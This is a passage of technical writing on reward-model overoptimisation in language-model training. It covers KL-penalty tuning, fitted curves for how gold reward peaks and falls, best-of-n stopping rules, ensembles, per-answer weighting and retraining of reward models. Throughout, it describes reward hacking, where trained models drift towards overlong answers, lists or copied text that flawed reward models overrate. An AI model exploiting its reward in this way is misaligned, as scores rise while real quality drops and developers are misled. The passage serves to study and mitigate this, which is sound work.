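The slope predicts the effect of slightly more optimisation under the KL-penalised training described earlier. Other methods weight the answers differently. In the simplified setting of Shang and colleagues, their formula implies that each answer counts in proportion to the square of its probability, so common answers dominate even more. The slope applies only to the current answers, so the developer has to measure it again as training continues.

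Keeping the reward model as accurate as possible would be the wrong goal, because it stays accurate if the language model hardly changes, and then the answers hardly improve. Ono and colleagues tried a more cautious form of training, which relies less on scores that a small change to the reward model could reverse. In the most cautious version, the Qwen reward model's average accuracy was 71.7%, up from 65.8%, but the trained model's win rate fell from 67% to 54%.

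The table of summary results shows the opposite mismatch: with five times as much preference data, the Qwen reward model's average accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, but the trained model's win rate rose from 67% to 95%. The researchers retuned the KL penalty for each amount of data, which may explain some of the improvement. Still, a designer who converted accuracy into return at a fixed rate, as Shapira and Azaria did for the human model, would have expected almost no change.

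The slope is harder to estimate than accuracy because a few very bad answers can determine it. About 400 independent pairs are enough to distinguish an accuracy of 55% from a coin toss at two standard errors. But if 1% of answers exploit a flaw in the reward model, a random sample of 400 answers will contain only about four of them. A developer can find more by also checking the highest-scoring answers, provided the estimate then weights those extra answers by how often they really occur.

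## How hard should a language model be optimised against a learned reward?

Developers who train a language model against a reward model have to decide how far to let the language model move from its starting point. The best distance seems to depend mostly on the reward model, and extra preference data justify going only slightly further. When the best distance is uncertain, stopping early is usually safer, because going too far tends to do much more harm than stopping short. In this section, accuracy means the correlation between the reward model's score and the target across the starting model's answers.

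### What the KL coefficient does

Training with a KL penalty of weight λ multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score/λ), as in the three-answer example from Gans. Multiplying every score by ten therefore has the same effect as dividing λ by ten. Whether a λ of 0.01 is a heavy or light penalty depends on how spread out the scores are.

A developer could also write the objective as w × average score − (1 − w) × KL divergence, where w = 1/(1 + λ). But w is a poor guide to what training will do, and 1/λ is a better measure of the effective weight on the reward model. When λ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the exponent becomes ten times as large, while w rises only from 0.91 to 0.99.

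If the starting model's scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the effect of λ has a simple form:

rise in average score = s²/λ, and KL divergence = s²/(2λ²).

When λ is half of s, the average score rises by two standard deviations, at a KL divergence of 2. When λ is a tenth of s, it rises by ten standard deviations, at a KL divergence of 50. The rise is proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, which researchers call d and treat as the distance the model has moved. If the target and the score are jointly normal and positively correlated, the target also keeps rising in proportion to d, but in experiments it often rises and then falls.

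### Two fitted curves

The first careful measurements of that downturn came from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* in 2022. A reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the gold reward. Its preferences between pairs of answers served as training data for proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Gao, Schulman and Hilton then optimised a language model against each proxy and found that two formulas described the gold reward well:

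best-of-n: gold gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold gain = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. In the best-of-n formula, a is the return on the first bit of distance and b is how fast that return declines. Its slope is a − 2bd, so the gold reward peaks at

d = a/(2b),

where the gain is a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper calls a/(2b) the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The slope of the second formula is a − b × log d − b, which gives a peak at

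d = exp(a/b − 1),

with a gain of b × exp(a/b − 1).

The best-of-n formula has the same form as the agent's gain over complete altruism in the two-player rule, w × ((µ − ρ) − kµw), where accuracy falls in a straight line with use. Replacing a with µ − ρ and b with kµ turns a/(2b) into (1 − ρ/µ)/(2k), the best weight from that rule. Shapira and Azaria assumed the straight line, whereas Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted theirs to data. They chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, then used it to predict results for up to 60,000, and the prediction held. The best-of-n formula is therefore much better supported than the two-player rule, although all the models came from one family and no people judged the answers.

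The reinforcement learning formula is less certain. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right near the starting point, but the alternatives that were tried either extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

Both formulas can be used to work out the cost of missing the peak. The table shows how much of the maximum gain remains at different distances, and the percentages are the same for every a and b:

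| KL divergence, relative to the best | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 75% | 85% |
| Half | 91% | 95% |
| Twice | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

With best-of-n, the choice of n hardly matters near the peak, because the KL divergence, log n − 1 + 1/n, grows only with the logarithm of n. If the peak is at a divergence of 6.25, the best n is about 1,400. Drawing 140 answers loses 4% of the gain, and 14,000 loses 3%.

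The choice of λ matters more. With normal scores, halving λ quadruples the KL divergence. According to the reinforcement learning formula, setting λ at half its best value loses 39% of the gain, while setting it at twice its best value loses 15%.

In the 2022 experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early. Runs with different penalties reached the same gold reward at the same distance from the starting model, and a heavier penalty only made the gold reward settle sooner. The researchers warn that this result could depend on their training settings. They ran their other reinforcement learning experiments with no KL penalty at all.

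They also compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from optimisation, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. Two sizes are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests that a developer who changes the language model and keeps the reward model could reuse a KL divergence that worked well before. A value found with best-of-n doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning, which needs a much larger KL divergence for the same improvement.

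### How much further more data lets a model go

More comparisons gave better gold rewards in the 2022 experiments, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton found no clean formula for how a and b change with the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one for the gain itself. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

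√min(log M, K).

If K is smaller than log M, the model can't make full use of what the reward model has learned. Increasing the distance K beyond log M has no further benefit, so K should grow with log M.

In the proof, answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a random fraction p of all answers is relevant to each prompt. Two separate arguments establish the upper limit on the gain.

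A model's KL divergence from one that doesn't depend on the rewards limits how much its average reward can rise. The model that doesn't depend on the rewards gets the average reward. By a standard inequality from information theory, a model at a KL divergence of K from it can exceed that average by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. Choosing t to minimise this bound gives a limit of σ√(2K). Roughly speaking, a KL divergence of K lets a model pick the best of about eᴷ answers, and the best of N normal draws is about σ√(2 log N) above average, so the gain is again about σ√(2K).

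The amount of data also limits the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so the model can do no better than find the best of those 2pM. The gain is therefore at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

Aouad and colleagues show that a model can get close to these limits. They choose about √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which uses all M comparisons and reveals the full ranking. The model then draws about eᴷ of the relevant answers and returns the highest-ranked one. Because this method uses only √(2M) answers, the log M in the upper limit becomes about half of log M. The theory therefore determines the growth of the gain to within a factor of √2, but the ideal K only to within a factor of about two.

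Logarithms grow slowly, so adding comparisons has little practical effect. If every answer is relevant to every prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the upper limit from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. If K grows in proportion to log M, it should roughly double over that range. With normal scores and an unchanged spread, λ should then be only about 30% lower for 500 times as much data.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model compared them in pairs. The researchers trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. They then found the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach with each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each.

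For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain across ten amounts of data, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Across all three proxy sizes, √log M explained 97–99% of the variation when the gold model's labels were exact, and 95–96% when the researchers added random errors that changed a third of the labels.

This is strong evidence that returns to data diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. Plain log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy (99.0%), and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The test also measured the height of the peak, and didn't directly check whether the best K grows with log M. The researchers imitated training with a KL penalty by reweighting the stored answers instead of training a model.

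The theory also can't explain why the gold reward falls after its peak. In the proof, the proxy is the best possible estimate of each answer's reward given the comparisons, so optimising it too hard wastes effort but doesn't lower the gold reward. A real reward model makes worse use of its data. The formula is therefore better suited to predicting the benefit of more data than to deciding when to stop optimising.

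### A guarantee based on accuracy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) connect the penalty directly to the reward model's accuracy. They replace KL divergence with χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which averages how many times more likely each answer has become, rather than the logarithm of that ratio, and then subtracts 1. This penalises answers that used to be rare much more heavily. If a model now always gives an answer it used to give 2% of the time, the χ² divergence is 49, compared with a KL divergence of 3.9.

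Let r be the correlation between score and true value among the starting model's answers, and measure both gains in standard deviations among those answers. Then

true gain ≥ (score gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) / r.

The proof starts by subtracting r times the true value from the score, which leaves a part that is uncorrelated with true value and has variance 1 − r². Changing the distribution of answers can shift the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². The uncorrelated part can therefore contribute at most √(1 − r²) × √χ² to the score gain, and the rest of the gain must come from true value.

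In the three-answer example, r is 0.88 and the average true value starts at 0.743. The guarantee works out as follows for four of the KL coefficients from that example:

| λ | Score gain (standard deviations) | √χ² | Guaranteed true value | Actual true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.799 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.830 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 1.03 | 1.70 | 0.782 | 0.784 |
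| 0.005 | 1.16 | 4.80 | 0.542 | 0.555 |

A developer could calculate the fourth column without judging any of the optimised model's answers, using only the scores, the change in probabilities, and the correlation and spread among ordinary answers. In this example the guarantee also peaks at about the right amount of optimisation.

Maximising the guarantee is the same as maximising

average score − λ × √χ², with λ = (standard deviation of scores) × √(1 − r²).

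A perfectly accurate reward model needs no penalty, and one with a correlation of 0.9 needs a λ of 0.44 standard deviations. In the three-answer example, the formula gives a λ of 0.034. The model then gives the good first answer 95% of the time and the overrated third one 5% of the time, for an average true value of 0.875. With a KL penalty, the highest average true value at any coefficient is about 0.862.

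The guarantee has to cover every possible proxy with a given correlation, including badly behaved ones, so it can be far too conservative. If the scores are normal and r is 0.71, it ensures an improvement from best-of-n only up to n = 12, although true value would keep rising as n grows if the errors were normal and independent. With a correlation of 0.9, the limit is between n = 50 and n = 60. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that for any correlation there are cases in which real improvement is possible but the guarantee can't ensure any.

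Limiting KL divergence also gives a guarantee, but a weak one. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that if a reward model's errors all lie within a range of width R, a KL divergence of K can widen the gap between average score and average true value by at most R × √(K/2). The gap can't widen by more than R anyway, so this bound is useful only when K is below 2, and many training runs exceed that.

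If a model takes many actions in a row, the penalty also needs to cover the situations those actions lead to. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations, a program chooses insulin doses for a patient, and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. Doses only slightly smaller than the starting program's take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range over time. Penalising changes in doses alone gave no improvement over the starting program, whichever divergence the researchers used. Penalising changes in both glucose and doses cut measured health risk by about a third. The two kinds of penalty are the same for a chatbot that gives one answer to each prompt.

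### Finding the stopping point for best-of-n

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer with one batch of reliably judged answers can calculate the best n from them instead of depending on a general formula. The method converts each answer's score to a percentile u between 0 and 1. Best-of-n then returns an answer at percentile u with a density of n × uⁿ⁻¹. Raising n slightly makes answers above the percentile exp(−1/n) more likely and those below it less likely. With n = 10, for example, the top 9.5% of answers become more likely.

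At the best n, the true value gained from the answers that become more likely equals the value lost from the others. In symbols, the average over all percentiles of

true value × (1 + n × log u) × uⁿ⁻¹

is zero. The developer scores a batch of answers with the reward model, has a better judge evaluate the same answers, and solves for n.

In Khalaf and colleagues' simplest example, an answer at quantile u of the learned reward has a true value proportional to u¹² × (1 − u). True value therefore peaks at about the 92nd percentile, and the answers with the very highest reward are poor. If the best answer has a value of 1, a single draw averages 0.19. Picking the highest-reward answer from n draws raises the average to 0.68 at n = 12 or 13, but the average falls to 0.27 at n = 100 and drops below that of a single draw once n passes 156.

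They state that the curve can turn at most once for any true reward with an upper and lower limit, which is too general. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its score is between the 65th and 75th percentiles or between the 99.875th and 99.925th, and 0 otherwise. The average value is 0.10 for a single draw, 0.15 for best-of-3, 0.01 for best-of-20, 0.19 for best-of-1,000 and almost zero for best-of-10,000, so the curve turns three times. The claim holds if true value rises and falls at most once as the percentile increases. Since a developer can't be sure of that in advance, it is safer to use the judged batch to calculate the whole curve than to solve for a single turning point.

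Khalaf and colleagues also tested small reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, using 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. The gold reward more often rose and then fell when there were fewer comparisons or when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Some reward models lowered the gold reward from the second draw onwards, so it was best not to use them. With a few others, the gold reward was flat or falling at first and rose only when n was large. A developer who stopped at the first sign of decline would have missed that improvement, although it might not have been worth the computation needed for so many draws.

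The same batch of answers can help a developer choose λ. If the number of answers drawn is random (one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution) and the score is the percentile, keeping the top answer gives almost the same result as ideal training with a KL penalty. For the same average score, the KL divergences differ by less than 0.01. A developer could therefore preview a range of penalties on stored answers before training. Real training may reach a given score in a different way, so the preview can only narrow the range of coefficients to try.

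### What a wrong coefficient costs

Laidlaw and colleagues measured the cost directly by training a language model with nine different coefficients for each kind of penalty. The language model had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxy reward model 70 million and the gold reward model 8 billion. The starting model's gold reward was 16.37, and training with no penalty reduced it to 9.16. The table gives the median of five runs:

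| Coefficient | χ² penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00008 | 9.20 | 8.80 |
| 0.00025 | 14.05 | 9.48 |
| 0.0008 | 16.94 | 8.84 |
| 0.0025 | 16.84 | 14.22 |
| 0.008 | 16.71 | 12.73 |
| 0.025 | 16.59 | 16.81 |
| 0.08 | 16.43 | 16.52 |
| 0.25 | 16.22 | 16.33 |
| 0.8 | 16.13 | 16.25 |

With the KL penalty, the best coefficient was 0.025. Making it about three times smaller lowered the score by 4.1 points, while making it about three times larger lowered it by only 0.3. The heaviest KL penalty left the model 0.12 points below where it started. With the χ² penalty, too small a coefficient also did more harm than too large a one, but a wider range of coefficients worked. Five coefficients, from 0.0008 to 0.08, improved on the starting model, compared with two for the KL penalty.

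A coefficient with a good median result can still produce a very bad run. Laidlaw and colleagues also had another language model compare the trained models' answers with the starting model's. At the best χ² coefficient, all five runs won between 52% and 54% of the comparisons. At the best KL coefficient, the median was 51.5%, but the worst run won only 12%. The next KL coefficient up, 0.08, gave a slightly lower median gold reward but much less variation between runs, so it would probably have been the better choice for a developer who will train only one model.

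The improvements were small even at the best coefficients, perhaps because the proxy was so small. The sweep also doesn't test the λ given by the theorem, because in this experiment the researchers penalised χ² instead of its square root.

Wahi gives an example that is simple enough to calculate exactly. A model has five possible answers, with starting probabilities of 50%, 30%, 16%, 3.5% and 0.5%. Their true values are 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0, 0.45, 0.8, 0.92 and 1. Among the starting model's answers, the correlation between score and true value is 0.93, but the two highest scores go to rare answers that aren't very good. Wahi uses λ for the weight on the score, which is 1/λ in the notation here:

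| Weight on the score (1/λ) | KL divergence | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 6 | 1.15 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1.69 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 2.66 | 0.92 | 0.40 |

The best weight is about 6. Any weight from 4 to 9 gives an average true value within 5% of the maximum, so the developer doesn't need to find the best weight exactly. As in the three-answer example, the average score wouldn't help find it. With best-of-n, the average true value peaks at 0.68 when n = 8, and from n = 87 onwards it is lower than for a single draw.

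In a second version, the reward model's largest error is on the most common answer, which it scores 0.9 although the answer is worthless. Giving that score any weight, however small, makes the language model worse. A KL penalty offers little protection because the worthless answer is already common. But the correlation between score and true value is −0.43 among the starting model's answers, so a developer who judged an ordinary sample of them would know not to use the reward model at all.

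## Should every answer's score get the same weight, and when should the proxy be retrained?

A reward model is more reliable on some answers than on others, so any single weight is too low for its reliable scores and too high for its unreliable ones. Developers can do better by giving less weight to scores that look unreliable, and in some experiments this prevented most of the damage from over-optimisation. But this works only if developers have some way to tell which scores are unreliable. If every available reward model makes the same mistake, they need new information, such as fresh comparisons or answers that a program can check. In this section, accuracy again means the share of answer pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as the target.

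### What a single weight wastes

Suppose a developer has 100 answers whose true quality has a variance of 1. The reward model's errors have a variance of 0.25 on half of the answers and 4 on the other half. The shrinkage formula gives scores a weight of 0.8 in the reliable half and 0.2 in the noisy half.

The highest raw score almost always belongs to a noisy answer, whose true quality averages about 1.0. If the developer multiplies each score by its own weight before choosing, the winner nearly always comes from the reliable half, and its quality averages about 2.0. Multiplying every score by the same weight wouldn't help, because the ranking would stay the same. Raising the KL coefficient during training has a similar drawback, because it weakens the influence of reliable scores as well as noisy ones.

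### Discounting scores that could easily flip

Ono and colleagues give each answer its own weight during training. The language model writes eight answers to a prompt, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the reward model gets the sign wrong, training makes a bad answer more likely or a good one less likely.

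The final layer of a reward model multiplies each of an answer's features by a coefficient and adds up the results. Changing the coefficients changes an answer's advantage by at most the size of the change times the distance between the answer's features and the group's average features. The smallest change that brings the advantage to zero is therefore

Δ = |advantage| / distance from the group's average features.

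Ono and colleagues allow for the right coefficients being up to ε away from the learned ones, and they train on the worst advantage within that range. The worst case takes ε × distance off the size of the advantage, which is the same as multiplying the advantage by

weight = 1 − ε/Δ.

As an illustration, suppose the reward model has two features, relevance and length, with a coefficient of 1 on relevance and 0 on length. Four answers differ from their group's average by (0.7, 2.4), (0.6, 0), (−0.1, −0.8) and (−1.2, −1.6) on the two features. With ε = 0.2, the weights are:

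| Answer | Advantage | Distance | Δ | Weight | Weighted advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 2.50 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.81 | 0.12 | −0.61 | 0.06 |
| D | −1.2 | 2.00 | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.80 |

Answer A has the highest score but is also much longer than the others. A coefficient of −0.29 on length would cancel its advantage, so the method discounts A heavily and encourages B the most. C is so close to the average that its weight is negative, so training makes it slightly more likely rather than less.

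In each batch, Ono and colleagues set ε so that a chosen fraction of the answers have a Δ below it, and those answers get negative weights. For the smaller Pythia model the best fraction was 40%, and training moved those answers in the opposite direction from their scores. As a result, training pushes down an answer just above the average and pushes up a similar one just below it. Setting negative weights to zero would avoid this reversal, but Ono and colleagues chose not to.

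They compared the method with ordinary training and three rivals. One was an ensemble of three reward models with a penalty for disagreement. BSPO keeps the language model close to answers that it might originally have given. AdvPO, from *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), penalises uncertainty that it estimates from a single reward model. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer:

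| Task and model | Before training | Equal weights | Ensemble | BSPO | AdvPO | Per-answer weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 16% | 21% | 6% | 40% | 47% | 60% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 27% | 67% | 60% | 78% | 58% | 66% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25% | 64% | 38% | 50% | 69% | 72% |
| Summaries, Qwen 3B | 36% | 90% | 82% | 63% | 90% | 91% |
| Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | 38% | 27% | 38% | 31% | 36% | 49% |
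| Instructions, Qwen 3B | 48% | 42% | 47% | 44% | 49% | 51% |

Per-answer weights came first in five of the six rows, but the lead is clear only for the smaller Pythia model and for the smaller Qwen model on instructions. The other leads are small enough to be due to chance. The ranking for the smaller Pythia model stayed the same when a language model from another family judged the summaries.

Stopping ordinary training at its best point would have done nearly as well in the first row. Its win rate reached 55.8% before falling to 21%, but it is hard to know when to stop. Much of the method's benefit also comes from giving less weight to answers with small advantages. A version that ignored the features and used only the size of the advantage reached 54%.

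The win rate depends heavily on the fraction of weights that are negative. With the smaller Pythia model, a fraction of 10% gave a win rate of 20%, no better than equal weights, while 20% gave 30%. With the smaller Qwen model, no fraction beat equal weights. When the Pythia reward model had overfitted to 2.3 million comparisons, every fraction did worse than equal weights, with win rates of 43% to 56% instead of 64%. Ono and colleagues chose the fraction using the gold model, so a developer would need a reliable judge to choose it in practice.

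The method adds almost nothing to training time, but it doesn't replace the KL penalty. With a KL coefficient of 0.001, the smaller Pythia model's gold reward collapsed with or without per-answer weights.

### Using disagreement as a warning

Another way to spot unreliable scores is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same comparisons, with different random starting values for the final layer and the data in a different order. They then optimised

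average score − c × variance of the five scores.

If all five models give an answer a score of 1, it keeps that score. If they give another answer 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0, its average is 1.2 and its variance is 1.36, so with c = 0.5 its score falls to 0.52. A simple average would rank the second answer higher. Coste and colleagues also tried a more cautious rule that uses the lowest of the five scores.

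They tested these rules with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and in some runs they flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among people. Under best-of-n with flipped labels, ensembles of small reward models ended with gold scores about 75% higher than single reward models did on average. Optimising the simple average eventually lowered the gold score, but neither cautious rule lowered it at any n up to 12,500.

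In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation on their own, but preventing it also took a KL coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. Discounting individual answers therefore let the researchers give the reward much more weight overall. Most reasonable values of c worked, and using five models instead of four helped little.

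With flipped labels, the variance between the reward models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when training used their simple average, but by only about 20% when it used the variance penalty. Without the penalty, the language model had apparently moved towards answers that some of the reward models overrated.

These results didn't carry over to Ono and colleagues' summaries, where the ensemble lowered the smaller Pythia model's win rate from 16% to 6%. Their ensemble had only three members, and Coste and colleagues had found a noticeable gap between three members and four. The members were also smaller than the reward model used in the other methods, but their size doesn't seem to be the reason, because three full-sized members did no better.

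### When every model makes the same mistake

An ensemble can't detect an error that all its members share. Suppose each reward model's error has a variance of 1, half of it from a shared error and half from an independent one. Averaging n models leaves an error variance of

0.5 + 0.5/n.

If true quality also has a variance of 1, the average of five models should get a weight of 0.63, compared with 0.5 for one model. Even with unlimited models, the weight can't exceed 0.67. If the errors were independent, five models would get 0.83. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly argues that adding correlated judges increases the number of votes more than the amount of information, and that disagreement reveals only the errors specific to each judge.

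In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that if the errors of an ensemble's reward models average out to zero, training with a larger ensemble gets closer to the result of training with the true reward. They also show that the harm from an error grows exponentially with its size and with 1/λ, where λ is the weight of the KL penalty. For example, when λ = 0.02, overrating an answer by 0.1 makes it about 148 times too likely relative to a correctly scored one. Averaging four models halves a typical independent error, and half that error would make the answer only 12 times too likely. Averaging is therefore especially useful when the KL penalty is weak, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the models share.

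Real reward models do share errors. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, and made five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary comparisons. But when two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time.

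Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining worked best. On summaries, best-of-n with such an ensemble beat the original model's output 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% when the members shared their pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. Simply averaging the members' scores was usually the best method or close to it, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement made little difference.

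Even the best ensembles failed to catch some problems. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the helpfulness data were lists, but after training with an ensemble, about 50% of the model's answers were. Summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original text. When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. In each case, the reward models all gave the changed answers higher scores. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models disagree near the borderline between good and bad answers, but can all extrapolate in the same wrong way far from their training data.

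The weight that Ono and colleagues use has the same weakness. Suppose the reward model in the four-answer example had wrongly learned a coefficient of 1 on length. The overlong answer A would then have a Δ of 1.24 instead of 0.28, and its weight would rise from 0.29 to 0.84. Δ is higher when a judgement is harder to reverse with a small change to the reward model, so a firmly learned mistake can get a high Δ.

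Later work has run into the same limit. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a group of evaluators gave a smoother reward than a single evaluator, but late in training the reward still rose while the model got fewer maths problems right. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which describes a recommendation ranking system, gives each reward model a different part of the data to make their errors less alike. Its tests compare whole systems, so they don't show how much the disagreement penalty contributed.

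Ensembles also take more memory and computing power. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces both by putting three final layers on one reward model, and reaches gold scores similar to those of three separate models. But the three layers rely on the same features, so they would probably miss the shared errors that different pretraining sometimes reveals.

### Adding rewards that a program can check

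For some prompts, a program can check the answer, such as by comparing a maths result with the known solution. *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025) uses the checker's result when there is one and a reward model otherwise, so the reward model's weight is either 0 or 1, depending on the prompt. ByteDance's *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar split, with a KL penalty only for the prompts that a program can't check. This makes sense because a reliable checker stays accurate however far training moves the language model.

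Developers can also use both signals on the same answer, since a checker can't tell a clear solution from a confusing one. The obvious method is a fixed mixture,

a × checker's verdict + (1 − a) × reward model's score.

Suppose a correct answer has a reward model score of 0.2 and a wrong but polished one has a score of 0.9. The correct answer ranks higher only if a, the weight on correctness, is above 0.41. A high value of a prevents such mistakes, but it leaves the reward model little influence over which of two correct answers ranks higher. Ranking every correct answer above every wrong one avoids this trade-off, with the reward model used only to order the answers within each group.

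Structured rules of this kind have done better than fixed weights in experiments. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) tried fixed mixtures with weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the checker. On checkable tasks they scored between 55.9 and 58.7, and all did worse than a method that keeps the reward model's scores within limits set by the checker's verdict. Since the three scores were within three points of each other, adjusting the weight more finely probably wouldn't have helped much.

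*VeriGate* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for rewards that score each step of a solution. It tested adding the checker's verdict to every step, using five weights from 0 to 1, and found this less effective than letting the verdict control when the step scores apply. The mixture can also change during training. *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid* (2025) describes schedules that move gradually from a graded reward to an all-or-nothing one, or the reverse. If the graded reward comes from a model that loses accuracy during training, it would make sense to move weight away from it over time.

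### Refitting to old comparisons

Developers can retrain an ageing reward model instead of trusting it less. Ackermann and colleagues do this without collecting new judgements, by using importance weighting. Each old comparison counts in proportion to how much more likely the current language model is than the original one to write both answers. If one answer has become three times as likely and the other twice as likely, the comparison gets a weight of 6. This makes the reward model fit best on the kinds of answers the language model now gives.

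They retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples, and also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest language model instead of the original. The win rates were:

| Task and model | One reward model throughout | Two reward models | Three reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
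| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Instructions, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The gains were large for summaries and small for instructions. In a longer run with the smallest Pythia model, the win rate rose from 71.7% with three reward models to 74.4% with four, but only to 74.9% with five. Retraining more often gave worse results, possibly because each switch of reward model resets a network that predicts average reward, which then needs time to become accurate again. With three reward models, the whole process took 653 minutes instead of 549.

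It's less clear that importance weighting caused the gains. The raw weights for whole texts vary enormously, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power of 0.001. This turns a weight of a million into 1.014, and a comparison that has become 10⁴⁰ times less likely still keeps over 90% of its weight. Powers up to 30 times higher also beat ordinary training, with no clear trend as the power increased. As mentioned earlier, changing only the KL penalty produced about two-thirds of the improvement in one comparison. Retraining may also help simply because the new reward model has different flaws from the old one, which the language model had learned to exploit.

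The weights need flattening because Ackermann and colleagues' bound on the reward model's excess error grows in proportion to the largest weight. The bound typically shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons, so if the largest weight rises tenfold, keeping the same bound takes about 100 times as many comparisons.

Ono and colleagues combined this retraining with their own method, per-answer weights. Summaries by the smallest Pythia model won 21% of comparisons after ordinary training, 57.6% with retraining, 60% with per-answer weights alone, and 62.3% with both. The two methods seem to prevent much of the same damage, so a developer who already uses one can expect only a modest gain from adding the other.

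### Collecting fresh comparisons

Reweighting can't add information that the old comparisons don't contain. In the earlier example with a straight-line reward model and an ideal summary length of 50 words, people preferred the longer summary in every old comparison, so no reweighting can teach the reward model that a summary can be too long. To teach it that, people have to compare some summaries longer than 50 words.

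How often people compare new summaries also matters. Suppose the average length starts at 30 words, and people compare new summaries each time it has changed by 10. The average rises to 40 and then to 50, where the new line is flat and training stops changing the length. If people compare new summaries only after a change of 40 words, the average jumps to 70. The new line then favours shorter summaries, and the next round takes the average back to 30. The same kind of cycle occurs when people game refitted scores, although nobody is gaming anything here. Fresh data therefore work best with a KL penalty that stops the language model from moving too far between rounds.

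Retraining requires good judgements of the fresh answers. Ackermann and colleagues tested a method that has the current language model write ten answers to a prompt and groups those with the same meaning. It then treats an answer from the largest group as preferred, although people don't necessarily prefer the answer that the model gives most often. Retraining on these automatic labels did worse than ordinary training in three of four settings. On summaries by the Qwen model, the win rate was 72.8%, compared with 80.5% for ordinary training.

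Human judgements avoid that problem, but they are slow and expensive to collect, and persuasive answers can mislead hurried judges. An ensemble can still help after retraining on fresh comparisons, because the new reward model will have its own errors. Coste and colleagues leave open how much ensembles would help when developers keep retraining on new data.

### Choosing between the remedies

To test whether per-answer weights are worthwhile, a developer can have a reliable judge compare pairs of the language model's current answers, sort the pairs by Δ or by disagreement within an ensemble, and measure the reward model's accuracy separately for the half that looks reliable and the half that doesn't. Suppose accuracy is 75% overall, but 90% in one half and 60% in the other. The formula for independent, normally distributed errors then gives weights of 0.90 and 0.10, instead of 0.50 for every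 answer. If accuracy is 75% in both halves, both get a weight of 0.50, so there is no reason to vary the weights by that measure.

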